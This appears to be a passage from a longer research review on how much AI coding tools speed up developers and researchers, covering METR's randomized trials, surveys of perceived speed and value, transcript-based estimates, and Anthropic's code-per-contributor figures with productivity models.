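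The most common objection was that the developers had too little practice with Cursor. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. Critics argued that asking a chatbot questions does not teach people to use a coding agent, so the trial had measured beginners. They pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI.

After METR published the paper, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Combining the two developers' results changes the estimated time saving for experienced Cursor users from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

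Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference to the result. The jsdom maintainer, who had hardly used coding agents before, doubted that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown and said that agents were not hard to learn. The experts who predicted large savings had been told that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor, which was below the true share.

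This is decent evidence that a few more days of practice would not have removed the slowdown. It provides almost no evidence about developers with hundreds of hours of practice, since the trial included at most two of them.

A further objection concerns other trials that METR might have run. An analyst with no connection to METR treated the study as one draw from many possible trials of AI coding tools, each with its own participants, projects and methods. On the log scale, the measured effect is then the sum of three parts:

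y = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average effect across all such trials, u is the difference between this trial's true effect and that average, and e is the error from the limited number of tasks. METR's interval accounts only for e.

One trial is not enough to estimate how large u tends to be, so the analyst used estimates from collections of medical and economic trials. The estimate for METR's own trial barely changed. But the probability that AI slows developers down on average across trials was only 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. Even under the assumptions that gave the narrowest range, the result of a new trial might be anywhere from AI halving the time developers take to multiplying it by 2.4.

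Those ranges depend heavily on the borrowed numbers, and there is no particular reason to expect coding trials to vary as much as drug trials. Coding trials clearly do vary a lot, though. The Copilot trial with the toy web server found a speedup factor of 2.26, compared with 0.84 in METR's trial. Applying METR's interval to programmers in general means assuming that the setting makes no difference, which is much less plausible than any assumption in the reanalysis.

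### What the trial can tell a model of AI research

At the time, the result supported the narrow conclusion that AI tools in early 2025 did not give these experts a large average speedup on small, well-defined tasks in mature code they knew well. This was still important, because such people do a lot of valuable programming and nearly everyone had expected the opposite.

Becker and colleagues list conclusions that readers should not draw from their paper, including that AI slows down most programmers. The list also covers work outside software, later models, better ways of using the same models, and people with much more practice. They thought AI might well bring substantial gains on small new projects and unfamiliar code, and they estimated that it sped up some of the developers in the trial.

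METR told potential recruits that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research. Several participants worked on machine-learning libraries, but their tasks were to fix and extend software, which is only part of a researcher's job. Engineers at AI companies also work in large codebases they know well, so the trial is fairly relevant to that work. It is much less relevant to a short script that a researcher writes for one experiment and then discards.

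If a modeler applied the result anyway, with coding as half of the job and the same mix of tasks as before, a day's work would take 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.19 = 1.10 days, and researcher output would be 0.91 times its level without AI. If labor has a weight of one half and compute stays fixed, research progress would slow to about 0.96 times its old rate. The ends of the confidence interval give 0.91 and just under 1 times the old rate.

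The trial is useful in a model mainly as a limit on how much AI could have been helping with this kind of work in early 2025. Its result is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI was already making expert maintainers 1.5 times as fast at their usual tasks. Modeling the slowdown as lasting would be a mistake, because a company that discovered it could stop using AI for the tasks where it does harm, which would bring the speed factor back to about 1.

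Because METR fixed the tasks in advance, the trial came close to measuring uplift on old tasks, which omits any benefit from switching to other work. The developers could probably have benefited from this, because they had some idea of where AI was useful. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest time savings, of a third or more.

METR later repeated the trial with newer tools to see how the effect had changed, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

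### Felt speed and measured speed

In an August note on how it had presented the study, METR (2025) wrote that the finding that people are bad at estimating speedup was much more robust than the slowdown. It had considered leading with that finding, but put the slowdown in the headline because playing it down would have been misleading if METR's own view of AI was too optimistic. The slowdown was also in some tension with METR's earlier research, which had found that AI could do tasks that take people an hour or two.

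The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is large compared with the uncertainty in the trial. Developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so developers overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If the true slowdown was only 2%, at the favorable end of the confidence interval, they still overestimated it by a factor of almost 1.3. A trial with sixteen different developers could easily have found that AI sped them up, but it would have been much less likely to find no gap between perceived and measured speed.

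The developers knew which tasks would take longer and, to some extent, which ones AI would help with most, but they were wrong about how much it helped overall. It may therefore be safer to ask people where AI helps them than how much, although the evidence for this comes from small subgroups.

It is unclear why they misjudged it. Less tiring work may seem to go faster, as the jsdom maintainer's account suggests, and time spent waiting for an agent may not feel like work. Some developers may also have misremembered, since their exit interviews took place about six weeks after their last task. Becker and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

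The trial also does not provide a standard correction for self-reports. The freelancers in the first Copilot trial underestimated how much time they saved, so dividing every reported speedup by 1.5 would sometimes make it less accurate. The size of the error presumably depends on the task, the tool and how the question is asked.

People can also be right about their own speed and still overestimate the benefit to their team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, compares a 2025 survey by DORA, a research program at Google, with activity records from the software company Faros AI. Most people in the survey felt AI made them more productive, but in the records, time spent reviewing pull requests rose steeply. By May 2026, Faros had data on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request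 had grown several times faster than those gains.

METR's trial would have missed the extra reviewing too, because it counted only the time of the person who wrote the code. Unreliable self-reports are the bigger problem for research on AI companies, since outsiders can rarely run trials there and surveys are much easier to obtain. When METR announced the result, it said it had become more pessimistic about using simple staff surveys to monitor how much AI was accelerating research inside these companies.

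## The late-2025 repeat and the developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. In this trial, developers took slightly less time with AI, but METR does not trust the estimate because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing from the data.

### Results of the repeat

METR again randomized whether developers could use AI on each of their own tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had been in the first trial. The 47 newcomers worked on a wider range of projects, some small or recently started. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The tools also differed, since many open-source developers had started using coding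 agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex during 2025.

| Group | Time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both intervals for the repeat include zero effect, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Weighting the groups by the precision of their estimates gives a combined estimate of about 6% less time, with an interval from roughly 16% less to 5% more.

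The evidence that something changed after the first trial is better. The returning developers' speedup factor is 1.45 times the one from the first trial, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Newer models are only one possible cause. Six of the original sixteen developers did not return, and those who did worked on different tasks after several more months to learn the tools.

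METR's estimated "speedup of -18%" for returning developers meant that they worked faster with AI, but the minus sign confused some readers. The review *Vibe Coding* lists the figure in the same column as the first trial's −19%, where the minus sign means slower, and describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from a slowdown to a gain. Others read the sign correctly but overstated the result. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned against posts that presented the repeat as evidence of an 18% productivity boost.

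The estimated saving also depends on the method of averaging. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reran the analysis for the returning developers and got 18% with METR's method, which counts a given percentage saving equally on short and long tasks, and 25% by comparing total hours. In the first trial, the same switch increased the slowdown from 19% to 24%. Total hours are closer to what a model of research labor needs, because they measure how much labor AI frees up. But Lijo found only nine returning developers in the public data and drew no further conclusion from them.

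Even with perfect cooperation, the repeat might have missed a modest effect. Lijo calculates that a trial as noisy as METR's first one would need about 1,350 tasks to reliably detect a 10% change in time.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the trial. More of them said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Those who refuse are probably the most optimistic about AI. If they also gain the most from it, leaving them out makes the measured speedup too low. Nobody has checked whether they do, and developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed. Still, it seems unlikely that optimism about AI is unrelated to the real gains, so some bias probably remains.

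In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Withholding such tasks also makes the speedup look too small. METR does not give the share of tasks withheld, but thinks it was a minority.

The pay cut probably made both problems worse, because it gave developers less reason to work without AI. But METR judges from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

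Withheld tasks distort the result. Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two, but the developer submits only the eight.

| Tasks | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight submitted | 16 | 15.2 | 1.05 |
| Two withheld | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All ten | 20 | 16.2 | 1.23 |

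The trial would correctly measure a speedup factor of 1.05 on the submitted tasks, but the factor for the developer's whole workload is 1.23. A larger sample would make the estimate of 1.05 more precise without bringing it closer to 1.23. If AI had instead made the eight submitted tasks take 10% longer, the trial would have measured a slowdown, even though AI would have cut the developer's total time from 20 hours to 18.6.

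There is a limit to this bias. Let s be the speedup factor on submitted tasks, h the factor on withheld tasks, and w the share of the workload, in hours by hand, that the developer withholds. The factor for the whole workload is

1 / [(1 − w)/s + w/h]

If developers withhold a share w of their work and the measured speedup factor on the rest is s, their true factor is at most s / (1 − w), even if AI would have done the withheld tasks instantly. The true factor is therefore at most 1.25 times the measured one if they withhold a fifth of their work, and at most twice if they withhold half.

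A few very long tasks can make w large, though. If the developer in the example also held back one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, the factor for the whole workload would be 40 / 18.2 = 2.2. But without AI, the developer might have skipped that task rather than spend 20 hours on it. In that case AI did not save 18 hours, and 2.2 overstates its benefit.

### Problems after the coin flip

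When developers withhold a task before the coin flip, the two groups of tasks remain comparable, and the estimate is still right for the tasks they submitted. But abandoning a task after the coin flip can make the groups differ. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on work that was going slowly, the remaining times without AI are too short, and the speedup again looks too small.

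METR considered this less serious than the refusals and withheld tasks. It said the same of three other problems, which could bias the result in either direction.

One difficulty is timing work done alongside an agent. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and also an hour with an agent, but the developer spends 40 minutes of the hour with the agent on another task. Logging the full hour gives a speedup factor of 1, which leaves out the other work that got done. Logging only the 20 minutes of attention gives a factor of 3, which leaves out the effort of switching back and forth.

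Some developers also said their finished work differed depending on whether they had AI. If they used AI to write extra tests and documentation, AI would seem to save less time than it did, and if they accepted worse code from it, it would seem to save more. Others had chosen different kinds of tasks to suit their agents, so the time saved could overstate the value gained.

METR concluded that its estimate is likely a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more definite, saying the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The measured times alone support that only weakly, since both intervals are consistent with no effect. That conclusion depends heavily on participants' reports to METR and on the argument that the missing data would have shown larger gains.

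### How much the effect varied

Missing tasks and developers can distort the average only if AI helps some tasks or developers more than others. TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of METR's public data, looked for such differences. It found a time saving of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

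This somewhat supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have shown larger gains, since developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no confidence intervals.

TFD's highest estimate for an individual developer was a 25% reduction in time, a speedup factor of 1.33. The highest of 57 noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance, although the statistical model reduces this problem by pulling each developer's estimate toward the average.

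TFD then made a rough guess at what the trial would have found if no tasks or developers had been missing. It assumes that half of the tasks are missing and that their savings would have been larger by the difference between the 12% and the 5%. It also assumes that half of the developers are missing and that all of them would have matched the developer with the highest estimate. Averaging these groups with the observed ones gives a saving of about 20%, or a speedup factor of 1.25.

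TFD deliberately uses values that favor a large speedup and does not present 20% as a best guess. The 20% figure could still be too low, because the developers who refused to take part may gain more than anyone in the sample. A task that goes from 20 hours to 2 takes 90% less time.

METR's trial design also doesn't determine how many tasks AI speeds up, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks in the first trial.

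### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six alternatives. The smallest change would be a shorter and more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. More developers might agree to a few days without AI than to several months of switching back and forth, and they might hold back fewer tasks. However, a few days is too short for long projects, where agents may now make the most difference.

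Giving all participants the same assignment would stop them from withholding tasks, but it would lose the realism of METR's trials. Randomizing by developer would reduce the number of withheld tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part and the study would need a larger sample. It would also let researchers compare each person's total output over the whole period, so nobody would have to divide working time among several agents.

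METR also plans to keep testing AI agents working without people. These tests avoid the recruitment problem, but they show which tasks AI can complete, not how much time it saves people. Questionnaires can reach people who would not join a trial. Self-reports contain errors, but METR is optimistic that careful wording, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could make the answers useful.

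Observational data include the heaviest users too, because nobody has to work without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million records of code changes, calendar entries and other work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but firms' software output did not rise in proportion. For agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. The firms chose when to adopt AI instead of being assigned dates at random, which can bias the comparison.

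Epoch AI, a research organization, asked language models to estimate how long the accepted changes to the code of Codex, a coding agent, would have taken an engineer without AI. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. This upper bound and METR's lower bound do not form a range around a single true value, because the first applies to people who build a coding agent and the second to open-source developers willing to work without one.

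Bowley doubts that anyone can still run a practical controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI. One option missing from METR's list is to compare newer AI with older AI. Developers would give up much less by working with last year's AI than by working with none, and the result would also be easier to use in a model of AI research.

### What a model can take from the repeat

Under the assumptions used to convert the first trial's result, including that coding is half of a researcher's job, the combined time saving of 6% multiplies researcher output by 1.03 and the rate of research progress by 1.015. The 18% saving among returning developers multiplies them by 1.10 and 1.05, respectively.

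A modeler should not use these as central estimates, because most of the known biases make them too low. They are not strict minimums either. METR calls its result a lower bound because some developers and tasks are missing from the sample, but sampling error could still have made the result too high. The combined interval runs from a factor of 0.95 to 1.19 for coding, or about 0.99 to 1.04 for the rate of progress. A modeler could reasonably treat that range as an approximate lower bound, put most of the probability above it, and use other evidence to decide how far above.

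Even this lower bound applies only to experienced open-source developers who used the tools of late 2025 and were willing to do half of their tasks without AI. Engineers at AI companies, who use AI for most of their coding, probably resemble the developers who refused more than those who took part. The repeat is much weaker evidence against claims of large speedups than the first trial was, because the developers with the largest speedups were probably the least likely to take part.

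## Why people report tripled speed but less than doubled value

Surveys can include developers who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast because of AI. The median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were much lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

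Part of the gap probably comes from work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but may not matter much to the project.

### One question about speed and three about value

The speed question was about how much longer tasks would take without AI. For the others, METR defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and it approached this in three ways:

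- how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, the team would have to hire as replacements
- a fraction of value, which was meant to be the reciprocal of the first answer, so that someone who would have needed two months should say one half

The first and third answers should have matched, but they differed noticeably. METR also expected larger numbers for replacements than for months, because several people have to coordinate and one person working longer does not. This difference between parallel and serial uplift did not clearly show up in the answers, so a modeler can't tell from the survey which kind respondents had in mind.

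For one of the value questions, respondents gave a median of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure, which they gave from memory, is close to how much similar developers in the 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up at the time, when it was slowing them down.

More than a third of the sample worked or studied at universities:

| Occupation | Respondents | Share of sample |
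|---|---|---|
| Academics and PhD students | 129 | 37% |
| Software engineers | 87 | 25% |
| Researchers | 71 | 20% |
| Founders and managers | 48 | 14% |

Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only 7 months. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. People reported larger gains in value if they used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups.

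### Reasons to doubt the answers

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and those who did may have thought about AI more than most or hold unusual views on it. METR's staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their speed, so they may have corrected for a mistake that other respondents were still making. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly toward the view that its staff corrected for the mistake, which would mean that most other respondents' answers are too high.

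Seven respondents gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at each case in detail. Two had published work that METR could check, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. Two more described results that did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though this looked more like a gain in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Seven people have almost no effect on the median, but if the highest answers are exaggerated, some of the more moderate ones probably are too.

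Checks for internal consistency are less informative, because someone who consistently overestimates AI would pass them all. METR discarded 10 of 359 responses that contained several contradictions or impossible answers, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100%. Removing these responses made little difference to most of the results.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is compatible with large gains, but METR considers it weak evidence. Employers get most of the benefit when their staff produce more, so the amount an employee would pay for a tool is a poor measure of its effect on output. A language model also estimated the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their whole wage. Actually taking the tools away from some respondents for a month could improve the survey by giving respondents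 a reason to answer carefully.

METR recommends that AI companies ask their own staff about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers and productivity researchers, who might be less biased than employees judging themselves. Even perfectly accurate answers would cover only individuals' contributions, leaving out research that AI does on its own and any gains from reorganizing the company around AI.

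### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Coding agents keep transcripts of their sessions, so researchers can estimate time savings without asking people to judge their own speed. In a February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, Amy Deng tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff members produced in January. For each person and day, Deng divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI.

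GPT-4o shortened each transcript, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results without AI. Deng told GPT-5 to include no time for work that the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

Deng measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents the person was using. If someone instructs three agents within one ten-minute window, and each then does work that would take a person an hour, the speedup factor is 180 / 10 = 18.

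The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Running more agents may well save more time, but seven people are too few to establish this. The extra work may also be less valuable.

Deng calls the results a soft upper bound on these people's productivity gain, and thinks the true gain was substantially smaller. One reason is that GPT-5 probably overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. In 34 cases where staff had made their own estimates, GPT-5's were usually within a factor of 2 or 3 of theirs, but mostly higher. It tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining, and it could not detect when a later session undid the work of an earlier one. It also estimated the time for a generic experienced engineer, whereas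 people mostly do work they specialize in and are faster at.

Several of the staff also estimated their own speedups over a few days. All of their estimates were below the figures from the transcripts. This is surprising because people often overestimate how much AI helps them, though METR's staff may be unusually cautious.

A second reason is that people used Claude Code for work they would otherwise have skipped. In Deng's data, one person assessed eight pull requests. About three and a half were work this person would not have done without AI, and these made up 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If that extra work was worth nothing, a measured 4x speedup would correspond to only a 2.1x gain in value.

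The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If a researcher spends four hours with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and another four hours in meetings, the factor for the whole day is (4 × 4 + 4) / 8 = 2.5.

The bound is soft because the staff also used chatbots and other agents. If those tools helped even more, staff productivity could exceed the measured factor, although Deng doubts that this happened. The ten-minute windows could also cause errors in both directions. One short message counts as ten minutes of work, while half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing may not count at all.

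Given these sources of error, the study can distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but not 2 from 3. It is good evidence that these people saved time on the work they gave to Claude Code, but weak evidence of how much more they achieved.

### Three answers for the same week

The researcher who spends half of an eight-hour day in meetings would have needed 20 hours to do that day's work by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is 20 / 8, or 2.5. Suppose the researcher also spent half of each day coding before AI existed. With AI, one of those earlier days would take one hour of coding and four of meetings, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 / 5, or 1.6. Value uplift lies between the two.

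The gap is wider when AI greatly speeds up a small part of the job. For example, an engineer might spend 36 hours a week on core work and 4 on dashboards, and AI might make the core work 1.25 times faster and the dashboards 10 times faster.

The old week's work now takes 36 / 1.25 + 4 / 10 = 29.2 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 40 / 29.2 = 1.37.

With a Cobb-Douglas value function, the engineer keeps dividing the week the same way. The 36 hours of core work now produce what used to take 45 hours, and the 4 hours of dashboards produce what used to take 40. The new week's work would have taken 85 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 85 / 40 = 2.13.

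Under Cobb-Douglas, a 1.25x speedup on tasks that take 90% of work time and a 10x speedup on the other 10% raise value by a factor of 1.25^0.9 × 10^0.1 = 1.54. This is the geometric mean of the two speedups, weighted by time. The other two measures are the harmonic mean, which is never larger than the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean, which is never smaller.

The engineer spends only a tenth of the new week on dashboards, but they would take up almost half of the hours if the engineer did all of that week's work by hand. If AI made dashboards 100 times faster instead of 10, the uplift on new tasks would rise to 11.1, but the uplift on old tasks only from 1.37 to 1.39.

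Value uplift also depends on how easily dashboards can stand in for core work. Here is the original example, with dashboards 10 times faster, for several elasticities of substitution between the two:

| Elasticity | Weekly hours on dashboards with AI | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.58 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 | 1.37 | 1.54 | 2.13 |
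| 2 | 18.8 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 5.37 |

At an elasticity of zero, the engineer needs a fixed number of dashboards for each unit of core work, finishes them quickly and spends the time saved on core work. At an elasticity of 2, extra dashboards are so useful that the engineer spends nearly half the week on them. A company could roughly tell which row applies to its staff by checking whether they spend more or less time on the tasks that AI has sped up most. None of the studies described so far measured this well.

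The survey's medians are easy to reproduce without extreme assumptions. In METR's example of documents and pull requests, if AI makes pull requests 5 times faster instead of twice as fast, the uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. People who report tripled speed but not quite doubled value could therefore be describing a consistent situation. They could also be guessing, since two value questions that should have had the same answer got different ones.

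METR had expected a bigger gap between speed and value. If an academic spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the speed gain for the whole week is at least 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the job and few people need the website.

### The link to the cost of living

Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. When some prices fall, people buy more of those goods, so the measured change in the cost of living depends on which shopping basket is used. A Laspeyres index uses the old basket and a Paasche index uses the new one. In 1924 the economist Konüs showed that, under certain conditions, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two indexes.

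Cunningham and Whitfill apply this result to AI by treating the hours a task takes as its price. In the dashboard example, the old basket of work falls from 40 hours to 29.2, which gives a Laspeyres index of 0.73. The new basket falls from 85 hours to 40, which gives a Paasche index of 0.47. The uplifts on old and new tasks are one divided by these indexes.

With AI, the engineer could do the old week's work in 29.2 hours, so they could do 1.37 times as much of everything in 40 hours. An engineer who chooses a different mix must prefer it, so value has risen by a factor of at least 1.37. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 85 hours, so in 40 hours the engineer could have done only 47% of each part of it. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so the old week must have been worth at least 47% of the new one, and value has risen by a factor of at most 2.13.

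Both halves of the argument assume that people choose their work well. Someone who wrongly believes that AI is good at debugging, and so does more debugging with it, could get less uplift on new tasks than on old ones. METR adds that people sometimes spend time on AI to learn the tools, which may benefit them only later. There is also no natural way to divide a job into tasks, and dividing it differently changes the results.

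### Work that was not worth doing before

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and if it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Two economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, wrote the accompanying note, and one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which can feel like an enormous gain in productivity. But he had built almost no such apps before, even with earlier AI tools, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

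The uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value from Cadillac tasks by any amount. If a task would have taken 1,000 hours by hand and nobody did it, we know only that it was worth less than 1,000 hours of work. It might have been worth 900 hours or only 2. A new task can therefore be very valuable, and a research team might now run an important analysis that it would never have had time for before. The time saved is the same whether the task was worth 900 hours or 2, so somebody has to judge the value directly.

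Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks may help explain why workers say they are 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. This seems a plausible partial explanation, but the same pattern could arise if adoption is slow or workers overestimate their gains.

Estimates based on chat logs have a related problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that the chatbot Claude could raise productivity across the economy by around 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it made the tasks in its conversations 5 times faster. The calculation is roughly 0.11 × ln 5, the Cobb-Douglas formula in logarithms. METR thinks the result is probably too high. Claude may well translate a particular paragraph 5 times faster without speeding up all of a translator's work by as much. If people move toward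 the parts of their job that AI does best, the speedup in the logs can be very large while the gain in value is very small.

The choice of survey answer greatly changes the result of a model of AI research. If labor has a weight of one half and compute is fixed, a value uplift of 1.4 to 2 multiplies the rate of progress by 1.18 to 1.41, while the speed answer of 3 would multiply it by 1.73. If respondents overestimated their value uplift by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in the 2025 trial did with their speed, the range would be only 0.97 to 1.15. Much of the estimated gain therefore depends on how accurately respondents judged their own uplift.

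### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists in general report much smaller savings. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. Most of the team works at Google or Google DeepMind, which develop and sell AI. Scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. That average covers only those who reported saving time overall, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

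If the scientists work 40 hours a week and put all seven saved hours back into the same mix of work, they produce at most 40 / 33 = 1.21 times as much. If they meant that this week's work would have taken seven hours longer without AI, the factor is 47 / 40 = 1.18. A threefold speed gain would mean that the week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI. Some of the difference must come from who was surveyed, since half of the technical workers in the other survey regularly used Claude Code, while many scientists work in laboratories. The form of the question may matter too, because people may be reluctant to say that they save more hours in a week than they work.

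The average factor for all scientists is probably below 1.2. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Among respondents who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. If the seven hours saved don't already exclude checking time, losing a quarter of them would reduce the factor from 1.21 to 1.15.

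Scientists could gain more than this by shifting toward work that AI has made easier, as the engineer did with dashboards. But many seem to be producing ideas faster than they can use them. Codreanu and colleagues found that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

A hypothesis that would have taken a week to develop by hand adds a week to the uplift on new tasks, even if no one ever tests it. But Codreanu said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the study had not assessed the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so the extra ideas may be less ambitious than the old ones.

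AI researchers can test most of their ideas on computers, which avoids the slow laboratory work that holds up biologists and chemists. Codreanu expects computational fields to benefit sooner for this reason, but Gamble notes that they are still limited by access to computing power, the cost of large simulations and the quality of data. A research team with three times as many ideas and the same compute for experiments would have to run smaller tests or leave more of them untested.

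## Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per contributor

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures output by the amount of code merged, whereas surveys rely on people's judgment of their own work. It reports that Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in the company's early years. In July 2026, Kwa argued that this increase implies a serial researcher uplift of more than 2, which would make AI more useful to Anthropic than having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

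Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree. The argument is based on records of what people at an AI company produced, and its assumptions are explicit enough to test.

### What Anthropic counted

Merged code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it. According to Kwa, merged code per person was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines Anthropic merged.

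Anthropic variously gives the baseline period for the eightfold rise as 2024, 2021 to 2024, and 2021 to 2025. The first two are nearly equivalent because output was flat in those years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, so an eightfold rise would be a larger increase. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of value. A programmer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has improved the code but added little to the count. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, though it also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

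The count also leaves out unmerged code, which matters for research because many experiments need only a short script that runs once. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* earlier estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged lines but closer to 90% of all useful code, including these scripts. Research code could therefore have grown by much more or much less than merged code, which also includes Anthropic's products and some automatically generated files.

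There is a little evidence that lines of code reflect the amount of work done. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the number of lines that one staff member committed each day correlated moderately with a language model's estimate of how long that day's work would have taken by hand. But writing unneeded code would raise both numbers, so the correlation is little evidence that the code was valuable.

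### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Suppose that a researcher spent a fraction *a* of the day on coding before AI, and that AI then makes coding *s* times as fast without speeding up anything else.

Let x be the amount of code the researcher produces and z the amount of other work, both as multiples of their levels before AI. With σ now the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, the CES formula gives the value of the researcher's output:

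Y = [a × x^ρ + (1−a) × z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1) / σ

Before AI, x and z are both 1, so Y is 1. The value of Y with AI is therefore the researcher uplift, U.

If the researcher now spends a share t of the day on coding, then x = s × t / a and z = (1−t) / (1−a). The most valuable way to split the day satisfies

t / (1−t) = [a / (1−a)] × s^(σ−1)

As in the dashboard example, the split stays the same when σ is 1, and shifts away from coding when σ is lower and toward it when σ is higher. Putting this split back into the formulas for Y and x gives the uplift and the multiple of code output, M:

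U = [a × s^(σ−1) + (1−a)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = s^σ × U^(1−σ)

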